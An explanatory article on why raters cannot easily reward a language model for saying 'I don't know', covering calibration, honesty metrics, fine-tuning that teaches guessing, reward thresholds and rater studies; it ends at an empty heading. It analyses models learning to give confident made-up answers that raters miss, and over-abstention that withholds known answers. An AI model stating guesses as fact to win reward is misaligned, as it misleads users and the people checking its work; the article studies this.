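# Why human raters struggle to reward abstention without knowing what the model knows

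## Abstention, hedging and what it means for a model to know something

In research on language models, abstention means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and it can continue a question with something that looks like an answer whether or not it ever learned one. Researchers call an invented answer a hallucination. Developers want models to answer when they have the answer and abstain when they don't. Part of the training for this relies on raters, who write example replies or score and compare the model's replies. A rater can usually look up the answer to a question, but it is much harder to find out whether the model has it.

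Suppose we ask two models which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and both reply "I don't know". When we asked the same question ten other times, the first model correctly answered Idaho every time, while the second gave varying answers, including Texas, Wyoming and Oklahoma. "I don't know" is the right reply from the second model, which would otherwise have guessed, but a failure from the first, which could have given the user the correct answer. A rater who sees only the two identical replies can't tell which one to reward.

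Two distinctions, whether the question is known or unknown to the model and whether the model answers or abstains, give four cases:

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Known question** | A correct answer | Over-abstention: the model withholds an answer it could have given |
| **Unknown question** | Usually a wrong answer, now and then a lucky guess | A correct abstention |

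Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sort a model's replies in the same way in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*. A rater with an encyclopedia or an answer key (a stored correct answer for each question) can tell the two kinds of answer apart, except for lucky guesses, because "Idaho" and "Texas" are different words. Neither reference helps the rater tell the two kinds of abstention apart.

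### How a rater's judgement reaches the model

The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into a set of assistants called InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote replies to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This is behaviour cloning, also called supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a score. For each pair of replies to a prompt *x*, where raters preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, training reduces the loss

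−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) ),

where *r* is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred reply scores well above the other. In the last step the assistant produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its scores rise. Ranking, reward model and adjustment together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

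The score *r* depends only on the prompt and the reply, not on what the model that wrote the reply has learned, so both rodeo abstentions earn the same reward.

### Hedges and confidence

A hedge, such as "I think it is Idaho", falls between a flat answer and an abstention because it gives an answer but marks it as uncertain. Ouyang and colleagues list long hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes. Researchers draw the line between hedging and abstaining in different places. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as an abstention if it refrains from answering directly, including replies that communicate uncertainty or caveats. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) looks for phrases such as "I'm not able to". A few replies contained both such a phrase and the correct answer, and the paper counted these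 as correct when computing accuracy. In what follows, a reply that commits to an answer counts as a hedge rather than an abstention, however tentative its wording.

When a model hedges by stating a numerical confidence, calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for confidence assigned at random and 1 for perfect separation.

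A model that gets 60% of its answers right and assigns 60% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to abstain because it is the same for every question. If a model instead assigns 99% confidence to its right answers and 90% to its wrong ones, its calibration is terrible but its discrimination is perfect, and a cut-off at 95% would make it abstain on every question it would get wrong and answer all the others.

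Real models show a milder version of the same split. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports both properties for models released that summer. The confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna. But Luna's confidence was 12.4 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8.5 for Sol.

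*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured discrimination alone in 33 models on written exam questions and found family averages from 0.573 for Google's Gemma models to 0.777 for Anthropic's. Scores rose across several model generations. A newer model may score higher because its self-monitoring has improved and it assigns lower confidence to errors it still makes, or only because it no longer makes the confident errors that lowered its predecessor's score.

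### Truthfulness and honesty

A reply is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model has learned. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training text named Abraham Lincoln as the first president of the United States. That model is honest but wrong if it replies "Lincoln", and it is not being honest if something pushes it to give the true reply, "Washington".

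*Truthful AI* (2021) defines a system as truthful if, for every statement S, stating S implies that S is true. A system is honest if stating S implies believing S, and "undeluded" if believing S implies that S is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. But as *Truthful AI* points out, a system that believes nothing and states nothing satisfies all three definitions. A model that abstains on every question satisfies them almost as easily, provided nobody counts "I don't know" as a statement about the model itself.

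Any definition of honesty that is to govern abstention therefore has to demand answers too. Yang and colleagues require a model to answer the questions it knows and to admit to those it does not, and they score the two halves separately. Prudence is, roughly, the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains, and over-conservativeness the share of known questions on which it does. The honesty score is

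½ × ( prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness ).

A model that never abstains scores 50%. So does a model that always abstains.

All of this presupposes some access to what the model has learned, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, thought they had none. They wrote that measuring honesty would require comparing a model's reply with what the model takes to be the right answer, which they saw no way of finding out because they regarded the model as "a big black box". They measured truthfulness instead, by counting how often the model made up information that was absent from a text it had been given (21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3) and by running TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions.

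Later work is less pessimistic. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's belief by asking it a neutral question three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They treat consistent replies as a belief and inconsistent ones as "no belief", then compare any belief with what the same model states under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60), so the two properties do diverge in practice.

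This only partly answers the black-box objection. Under this procedure, a model that repeats the same false guess five times counts as believing it. The procedure also requires questioning one model repeatedly, which a rater who sees a single reply has not done.

### Unanswerable and unknown questions

Some questions call for abstention no matter who is answering. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner whose vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but does not mention the dog's weight. Other examples are questions with a false premise and questions nobody has found the answer to. A rater who reads such a question carefully can see what is wrong with it, write a suitable abstention, and use it as the label for any model. Questions about recent events are a borderline case, because whether a model should abstain depends on when its training text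 ends.

A question can be unknown to a model without being flawed. The rodeo question is clear and has one answer, and it is unknown only to models that failed to learn that answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the field, separates reasons to abstain that lie in the query from reasons that lie in the model's knowledge. It adds a third group that lies in human values, such as requests that would compromise safety, but those refusals are a different subject. Yang and colleagues make the same point by contrasting knowledge with harmlessness. People can decide where harmless replies end and harmful ones begin and apply that decision to every model, but the boundary between known and unknown is specific to one model and has to be found by testing it. Further training can shift that boundary, so a knowledge label made for one version may be wrong for the next.

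### Three meanings of "the model knows"

Testing whether a model knows something requires a definition of knowledge, and there is no agreed one. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, found five definitions in philosophy that could apply to language models. Some are demanding. Under one, a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for the football club Inter Miami only if it also accepts whatever follows from that. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions. Experimenters mostly use one of three cruder ideas.

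One way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask the same question several times and count the correct responses. The responses can differ because models usually pick each word partly at random. Researchers set different thresholds for knowledge. Cheng and colleagues call a question known only if all ten answers are right, whereas Yang and colleagues, in one of their methods, require only one in ten. A model can also be right by chance. If asked for any composite number from 1 to 100, it would be right about three times in four by picking numbers blindly.

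**The model assigns the answer a high probability.** A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This avoids the noise of sampling, but the probability is split among equivalent wordings, so "Idaho" and "the state of Idaho" each look less likely than the answer they both express.

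**The model's internal activity encodes the answer.** To test this, the experimenter trains a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the network as it processes a question and a candidate answer to predict whether the answer is correct.

A model's answers can differ from the answers that a probe of its internal states ranks highest. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine called B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The probe nevertheless ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second and every wrong answer below them. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 7% of questions the model gave no correct answer in 1,000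 attempts even though the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

For abstention, the first meaning is the most useful. A user who asks about the B58 will be told "BMW" and would be better off with "I don't know", whatever a probe can find inside the network. Here, "known" therefore means that the model can answer correctly when asked. Probes still matter because they show that a model may contain more information than its replies reveal, so even someone who questions it patiently can underestimate how much it contains.

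### Whether models can predict their own correctness

A model can abstain in the right places only if something inside it differs between questions whose answers it knows and those whose answers it doesn't. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported early evidence of such a difference in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They had models judge the probability that a proposed answer was true, and separately trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled for each trivia question.

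On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.864. The AUROC fell to 0.606 when the task was to supply the last word of a story, for which the model had no such training. The rodeo question comes from this study. The model put its chance of answering it at 18%, and at 78% once the researchers gave it an encyclopedia article about the Idaho hall of fame.

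A model's predictions about whether it will answer correctly might reflect only how hard a question is in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of equal size trained on different text and looked at the questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave itself a higher probability of success on the questions it got right than on those the other got right, but only by about six percentage points.

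Later studies disagree about whether that small signal is real. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B were about equally good at predicting from the question alone whether either of them would answer correctly, which suggests that neither had private information about itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues argue in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) that such tests hide the effect. Their three models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success can often predict another's. On factual questions where the models differed, probes on a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better than probes on the other models' activity, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

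This evidence suggests that an outsider who can judge a question's difficulty can predict most of what is predictable about a model's success. The three models are of similar size, and a label of "known" or "unknown" copied from one to another would have been right about four times in five. The remaining fifth are questions like the rodeo one, which one model can answer and the other can't. On those questions, even a probe on the model's own activity did much worse than usual.

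## Theory: when the right reward depends on what the model knows

People who write example replies for a model work from what they know or can look up, and they rarely know how much of it the model has learned. In December 2021, the AI researcher Leo Gao argued that this mismatch alone is enough to make a model hallucinate. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same argument in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) explained it at greater length that same month. All three looked to reinforcement learning for a remedy.

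### How correct examples can teach guessing

According to The Decoder's news report on the lecture, Schulman pictures a model as a graph of facts learned from its original training text, and fine-tuning as adding a procedure for reading answers off that graph. One training example might ask for the genre of Star Wars and give the reply "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains this fact, the model learns to give an answer that it has. Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and give the reply "Solo". Any rater who checked this reply would approve, because it is correct. But if the fact is missing from the graph, the example trains the model to produce a film title that sounds right.

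The model might simply memorise that one pair. Goldberg regards this as harmless but not very useful, because developers want a model that can answer questions nobody wrote an example for. If the training does generalise, the model learns to make up answers to new questions. Conversely, when the writer doesn't know an answer that the model knows, they honestly put "I don't know", which trains the model to withhold the answer.

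Gao made the point in terms of probability. Let *h* be something that the writer knows and the model doesn't, such as the state with the rodeo hall of fame. The writer's reply *y* depends on *h*. A model that imitates the writer without access to *h* can at best match the average over everything *h* might be:

P(*y*) = Σₕ P(*h*) P(*y* | *h*).

The model would produce the same replies if it picked a value of *h* at random according to its own beliefs and then answered as though it had looked the fact up. Suppose it gives Texas a probability of 40%, Wyoming 30%, Oklahoma 20% and Idaho 10%. If it perfectly imitates a writer who always has the answer, it will say "Texas" four times in ten. It will say so as confidently as the writer would have said "Idaho", so a reader can't tell from the reply that the answer was picked at random.

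Gao expected the problem to persist even in models more capable than people, because imitation gives a model no incentive to match its confidence to its knowledge. A difference in skill can cause the same problem as a difference in factual knowledge. An agent that imitates a person will use a calculator too rarely if it is worse than that person at mental arithmetic, and too often if it is better.

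Goldberg restricts the argument to questions a model must answer from memory. When the prompt includes a text to summarise or translate, the writer and the model have the same information, and imitation works well. Gao noted that developers could in principle make every task like this by adding everything the writer knows to the prompt, but people rely on too much unstated knowledge for that to be practical.

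The same problem can arise when another model writes the training answers. In 2023 many developers were training small models on ChatGPT's replies, and both Schulman and Goldberg expected the small models to learn to make up answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer. Goldberg added that they might also learn to abstain where ChatGPT had abstained, including on questions they could have answered.

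### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a writer produces replies to 100 questions, answering correctly where possible and otherwise writing "I don't know". The writer can answer 80 of them and the model can answer 50, with this overlap:

| | The writer knows and answers | The writer doesn't know and abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the model** | 45 examples of giving an answer it has | 5 examples of withholding an answer it has |
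| **Unknown to the model** | 35 examples of guessing | 15 examples of abstaining correctly |

Of the 80 answers, 35 teach this model to guess, and 5 of the 20 abstentions teach it to withhold what it knows, so 40 of the 100 examples teach it the wrong behaviour. Fact-checking would not reveal the problem, because none of the 100 examples contains a false statement.

The examples still have some use, because the writer's knowledge overlaps with the model's. The writer abstains on 15 of the 50 questions that the model can't answer (30%) and on 5 of the 50 that it can (10%). If a model could tell perfectly which questions it can answer and learned to abstain at these two rates, its honesty score, as defined by Yang and colleagues, would be ½ × (0.3 + 1 − 0.1), or 60%. A model that never abstains would get 50%. If the writer's gaps were unrelated to the model's, the two rates would be equal and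 the score would also be 50%, because the model would have learned only to abstain more often.

A more diligent writer would make this worse. If the writer looked up the remaining 20 answers, none of the examples would show abstention, and 50 of the 100 would teach the model to guess.

### Whether fine-tuning experiments bear this out

Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", but it rests on an assumption about what a model generalises from its examples, which only experiments can test. Most of the evidence supports the assumption. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies on short answers, long texts and instruction data, all of which found that models hallucinated more after fine-tuning on facts they had not known. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) similarly found that, in long texts, models hallucinated least when their internal activity indicated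 that they "believed" the claims in their training data.

However, training on unknown facts could increase hallucination for another reason. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,000 questions the models could already answer and 8,000 they could not. They then tested the models on other questions the models had answered correctly before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the unknown questions, accuracy held steady.

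To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues invented facts about places that don't exist. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". With realistic names, the damage to old facts grew steeply as the researchers added more new ones, but with codes there was almost none, even after a million new facts. The kind of name shouldn't matter if training simply instilled a habit of answering regardless of knowledge. The researchers conclude that interference is a main cause, meaning that new facts overwrite old ones that the network stores in a similar way. They also reduced the loss from about 15 points to about 2 by keeping the model's outputs close to those of an earlier version of itself, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well as under ordinary fine-tuning.

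This experiment counts errors on questions that the model used to get right. Gao, Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer, where a learned guess replaces an abstention. So the result doesn't refute them, but it means that some of the extra hallucination in earlier studies may come from forgetting, which would happen even if the writer's examples did nothing to encourage guessing.

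### Scoring the model's own answers

Goldberg proposes reinforcement learning as a remedy, using the term for any method in which an outside scorer rates the model's own replies. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so they score badly in the long run, and the model does better by relying on what it has learned or by abstaining.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

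*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

This is better than the 0 for abstaining whenever

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. It is 0.5 if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, 0.75 if it is 3 and 0.9 if it is 9. If there is no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most popular benchmarks score answers this way. It also gives the penalty needed for a threshold of *t*, which is *t*/(1 − *t*).

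The rule is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decide when to reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*. The best classifier then rejects whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. The point system above is the same problem on a different scale. An abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error scores 1 + *L* less. Dividing both by 1 + *L* gives *c* = 1/(1 + *L*), so the threshold 1 − *c* is *L*/(1 + *L*).

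A model can follow the rule without being fully calibrated. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, all that matters is whether the probability of being right is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

Nobody needs to know *p* to score the replies. The scorer checks each answer against the truth and gives every abstention 0, and the model's success rate determines whether answering or abstaining scores better on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a training procedure in which the model writes several replies to the same question. A reply becomes more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below.

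Suppose the two models in the rodeo example each give eight replies, with *L* = 1 and a score of 0 for abstaining. The model that knows the answer says "Idaho" seven times and "I don't know" once. Its average score is 7/8, or 0.875, so the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The model that doesn't know guesses seven times, gets one right by luck, and abstains once. Its average is (1 − 6)/8, or −0.625, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. Training pushes the two models in opposite directions even though the scorer gives both abstentions the same score and doesn't know which model knew the answer.

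Raters can therefore do this kind of scoring without knowing what the model knows, because they need only an answer key. Their ignorance is a serious problem when they write examples, since they would have to label every question by whether the model knows the answer. In the 100-question example, with *L* = 1 and assuming that the model's guesses are always wrong, a model that answers exactly what it knows scores 50. A model that copies the writer's pattern of answering and abstaining scores 45 − 35 = 10, and one that always answers or always abstains scores 0.

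This requires the scorer to recognise wrong answers, treat all abstentions alike and use penalties that someone has chosen. An answer key can meet these conditions, but a human rater may not.

### Raters who miss errors

Suppose raters catch a share *d* of the wrong answers and accept the rest as right. A wrong answer now loses *L* points when they catch it and gains 1 when they don't. Answering earns on average

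1 − (1 − *p*) × *d* × (1 + *L*),

and the answering threshold becomes

1 − 1 / (*d*(1 + *L*)).

| Share of wrong answers caught | Threshold if an error costs 1 | If it costs 3 | If it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With a penalty of 1 and raters who catch 60% of errors, a model that is right only one time in five earns slightly more by guessing than by abstaining. If raters catch only half, a wrong answer earns 0 on average, the same as an abstention, so any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. Experimenters can measure *d*, the share of errors that real raters catch. Schulman already thought missed errors were a problem in 2023. According to The Decoder, he noted in his lecture that labellers often lack the information to verify a statement, so RLHF rewards what sounds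 right.

The usual theory of faulty scoring would suggest a weaker effect than this. Rad and colleagues studied training in which every reply is either right or wrong, with no option to abstain. They showed mathematically that scoring errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as the scorer accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Their experiments with a small model on programming tasks supported this. When a model can only be right or wrong, all that matters is that right answers score higher on average, and missed errors narrow that gap without reversing it. But an abstention has a fixed score between the two, and missed errors can raise the average score of a wrong answer to that level or above. Raters who accept every right answer and half of the wrong ones easily meet Rad and colleagues' condition, so the model would keep learning to be right more often, but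 it would also stop abstaining.

A larger penalty helps, as the table shows. A developer who knew that raters catch 60% of errors could restore a threshold of 0.5 by raising the penalty from 1 to about 2.3. But *d* probably varies between questions. If raters catch 90% of errors on topics that are easy to check and 40% on topics that are hard to check, the same penalty gives a threshold of about 0.67 on the easy topics and 0.25 on the hard ones. The model would then learn to guess more on the topics where raters catch fewer errors.

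Large penalties can also discourage correct answers, because raters sometimes reject them. If an accepted answer earns 1 point, a rejected answer loses 9 points, and raters reject one correct answer in ten, then a correct answer earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average. Even a model that is always right would then gain nothing by answering.

Automatic checkers also reject correct answers, at rates that can vary with the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026, *Checking the Checkers*) reviewed 58 studies of scoring errors and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while systematic errors that a model can learn to exploit do more harm. One checker they describe rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. If it caught every wrong answer and each rejected answer lost 1 point, a model would need about a 0.98 chance of being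 right for answering to score better than abstaining on the hardest problems, and about 0.50 on the easiest. A model trained on those scores would learn to abstain on almost every hard problem, including many that it usually gets right.

### Raters who judge an abstention by the question

A rater who sees "I don't know" in reply to an easy question will probably mark it down. The rater can't see whether the model knows the answer, so they rely on how easy the question looks and what they believe a model ought to know.

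Suppose an abstention on an easy-looking question costs *s* points instead of 0. Answering is now better whenever *p*(1 + *L*) − *L* is greater than −*s*, so the threshold is

(*L* − *s*) / (1 + *L*).

With an error penalty of *L* = 1 and an abstention penalty of *s* = 0.5, the threshold for answering falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.4 points on average by answering and 0.5 by abstaining, so it would learn to answer. If the two penalties are equal, the model should always guess. Raters make the opposite mistake when they add half a point for abstaining on a question that looks obscure. This raises the threshold to 0.75, so a model with a 70% chance of being right would learn to abstain.

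The damage from this depends on how well a question's apparent ease matches the model's knowledge. On a question that the model nearly always gets right, the penalty for abstaining is harmless and may even help, because it widens the gap between the rewards for answering correctly and for abstaining. Ashuach and colleagues found that models tend to get the same factual questions right, so a rater's sense of what is generally easy should often match what a particular model knows. The penalty does harm when a question looks easy but this model can't answer it, and the rater also misjudges obscure questions that the model happens to know fairly well. A flat 0 for every abstention would have handled both kinds correctly, so on these questions the rater makes the reward worse by trying to account for knowledge they can't see.

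### Comparisons that give an order but no sizes

In ordinary RLHF raters don't award points. They rank replies, and researchers fit a reward model to the rankings. Imagine raters who check every fact and always rank a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. Let the fitted scores be *a* for a correct answer, *b* for an abstention and *c* for a wrong answer. Answering earns *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c* on average, so the threshold is

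(*b* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*).

With scores of 1, 0 and −*L*, the threshold is again *L*/(1 + *L*). But these raters never said how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, so their ranking is equally compatible with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95.

The reward model settles on particular scores anyway, and it gets them from how often raters agree. Its training loss treats σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)) as the probability that a rater will choose *y*₁ over *y*₂, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over an abstention 95% of the time and an abstention over a wrong answer 70% of the time, perhaps because some of them like a reply that at least tries. The fitted gaps are then

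*a* − *b* = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and *b* − *c* = ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85,

and the threshold is 0.85/3.79, or about 0.22. If we swap the two percentages, it is about 0.78. In neither case did anyone decide how confident the model should be before it answers. Perfect agreement doesn't help, because the best-fitting gap is then infinite, and the gap that the reward model ends up with depends on such things as when the training stopped.

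Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved more generally that no training method that uses only comparisons is guaranteed to find the model its developer would most prefer, because comparisons don't show how to trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another. In their example, the worse reply in one pair has an obvious spelling mistake, and the worse reply in another pair has dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would choose the better reply nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. Datasets also usually contain only one comparison per pair, which is not enough to show how often raters would agree. The Decoder reports that Schulman made a similar complaint about OpenAI's reward model, which predicted which of two answers was better but not by how much.

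Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking raters how much they would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. Their five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of replies and reported that it took only about 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better reply. A reward fitted to these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a reward fitted to choices. That is to be expected, because only the first was trained on amounts. The pairs also came from general conversations, not from tests of abstention. Still, the method would let raters say how bad a wrong answer is, though it wouldn't help them notice one or tell them whether a model that abstained could have answered correctly.

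### Two cautions about reinforcement learning

Goldberg thought that even a well-designed reward might fail, partly because training can only strengthen replies that the model produces. If it never produces "I don't know", that reply can't be rewarded. Similarly, in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a kind of reply that starts with zero probability stays there. A small starting probability still makes progress slow. If the model abstains once in 1,000 replies and writes eight replies per question, an abstention will appear for about one question in 125.

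Gao saw a further obstacle in the penalty that developers usually apply when a model moves too far from its starting version. The penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward, but it discourages corrections to the model's confidence as much as any other change.

The usual workaround for the first problem is to train the model first by behaviour cloning on some examples of abstention, then by reinforcement learning. In Schulman's version, cloning teaches the model that it can express uncertainty or challenge a premise, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. The writer of the first examples still doesn't know what the model knows, but this matters less because later scoring can correct misplaced abstentions.

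Goldberg also worried that the model would learn to abstain too much. Goldberg suggests giving a correct answer a very high score, an abstention a medium-low score and a wrong answer a strongly negative score, but admits that this is "not easy to get right".

A reward can set the threshold for answering, but it can't guarantee that the model can tell which questions fall above it. The earlier model gets 60% of its answers right and is 60% confident in every one. With a 1-point penalty for errors, it gains an average of 0.2 points per question by answering everything, so it should never abstain. With a 9-point penalty, it loses an average of 3 points per question by answering everything, so it should always abstain. It does best to answer every question when the penalty is below 1.5 points and none when it is above, so no penalty gives it a reason to answer some questions and decline others.

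## Experiments on raters: telling true answers from false ones

The effect of raters' feedback on abstention depends on how many wrong answers the raters catch and how heavily they mark down a reply that declines to answer. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied both.

The researchers collected 900 texts, written by four language models and by people, that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including false statements and refusals of reasonable requests. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important.

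### Refusals are easier to spot than false statements

The researchers collected five sets of marks for 200 pairs of texts and measured how much the raters agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for refusals, at 0.94, and lowest for factual errors, at 0.64. Raters can recognize a refusal just by reading the reply, but they have to check a statement to know that it is false. Even 0.64 may overstate how well raters check facts, because raters who all miss the same error still count as agreeing.

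The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score that the other group gave. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The estimate for refusals rests on few cases, since raters found them in about 2% of the texts, or roughly 17.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly gave it the lower rating more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors in these texts, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that raters form a general impression of a reply and let it influence their other judgements.

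### Raters miss more errors in confident text

A confident tone might create a favourable impression of this kind. To test this, the researchers had models write another 1,500 texts, following instructions that the raters didn't see. Some instructions told the model to write authoritatively and persuasively, and others told it to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the texts actually contained, the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves. The rates below exclude refusals.

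| Hidden instruction | Texts that raters marked as factually wrong | Texts that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Even if every text that raters marked was wrong, they caught at most about 21% of the wrong texts written without a special instruction, 9% of the wrong authoritative texts and 57% of the wrong cautious ones. A 1-point penalty for errors doesn't discourage guesses if raters catch less than 50% of the errors, and the first two figures are well below that. Raters also marked more errors in the cautious texts than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious texts, which tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong.

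The raters had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for every kind of error.

Raters also gave higher overall scores to texts they found more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers could not tell whether an assertive tone raised the scores or good texts simply seemed more assertive. In either case, training a model on such scores encourages firmly stated guesses, since raters are less likely to catch them and may like them better.

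This works against abstention, because raters easily notice when a model declines and mark it down heavily, while they often miss a false answer and penalise it less. But the study is limited evidence for this. The "experts" were the researchers themselves, and they checked only about 60 texts for each kind of instruction, so the 20.3% in the table represents about a dozen wrong texts. Most of the tasks were also unlike factual questions. A model asked to summarise an article has the text it needs and no good reason to refuse, whereas it may decline a factual question because it never learned the answer. The error category covered only refusals of reasonable requests, and the instructions to raters explicitly allowed a poor attempt in place of a refusal.

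### Users prefer a false answer to an abstention

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States replies to 18 factual questions each, on subjects such as health, law and physics. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced a correct and a false answer to every question. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, two or four abstentions, with or without a reason.

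Participants noticed that something was wrong with the false answers, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones on a five-point scale. But they were still about 1.6 points more satisfied with a false answer than with an abstention. If a developer used these satisfaction ratings as rewards, even a model that was always wrong would earn more reward by answering than by abstaining.

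Giving a reason helped when abstentions were rare. When two of the 18 replies were abstentions, an explanation such as "I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants rated the remaining answers of a system that abstained no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

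These participants judged the replies as users, and raters who follow written guidelines might be more tolerant of abstention. Nahar and colleagues also assigned abstentions to questions in rotation, regardless of what either model knew. The low ratings therefore show how people react to abstention in general, but not whether they would give higher ratings to a model that abstained only when it lacked the answer.

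### A disputed experiment on RLHF and persuasion

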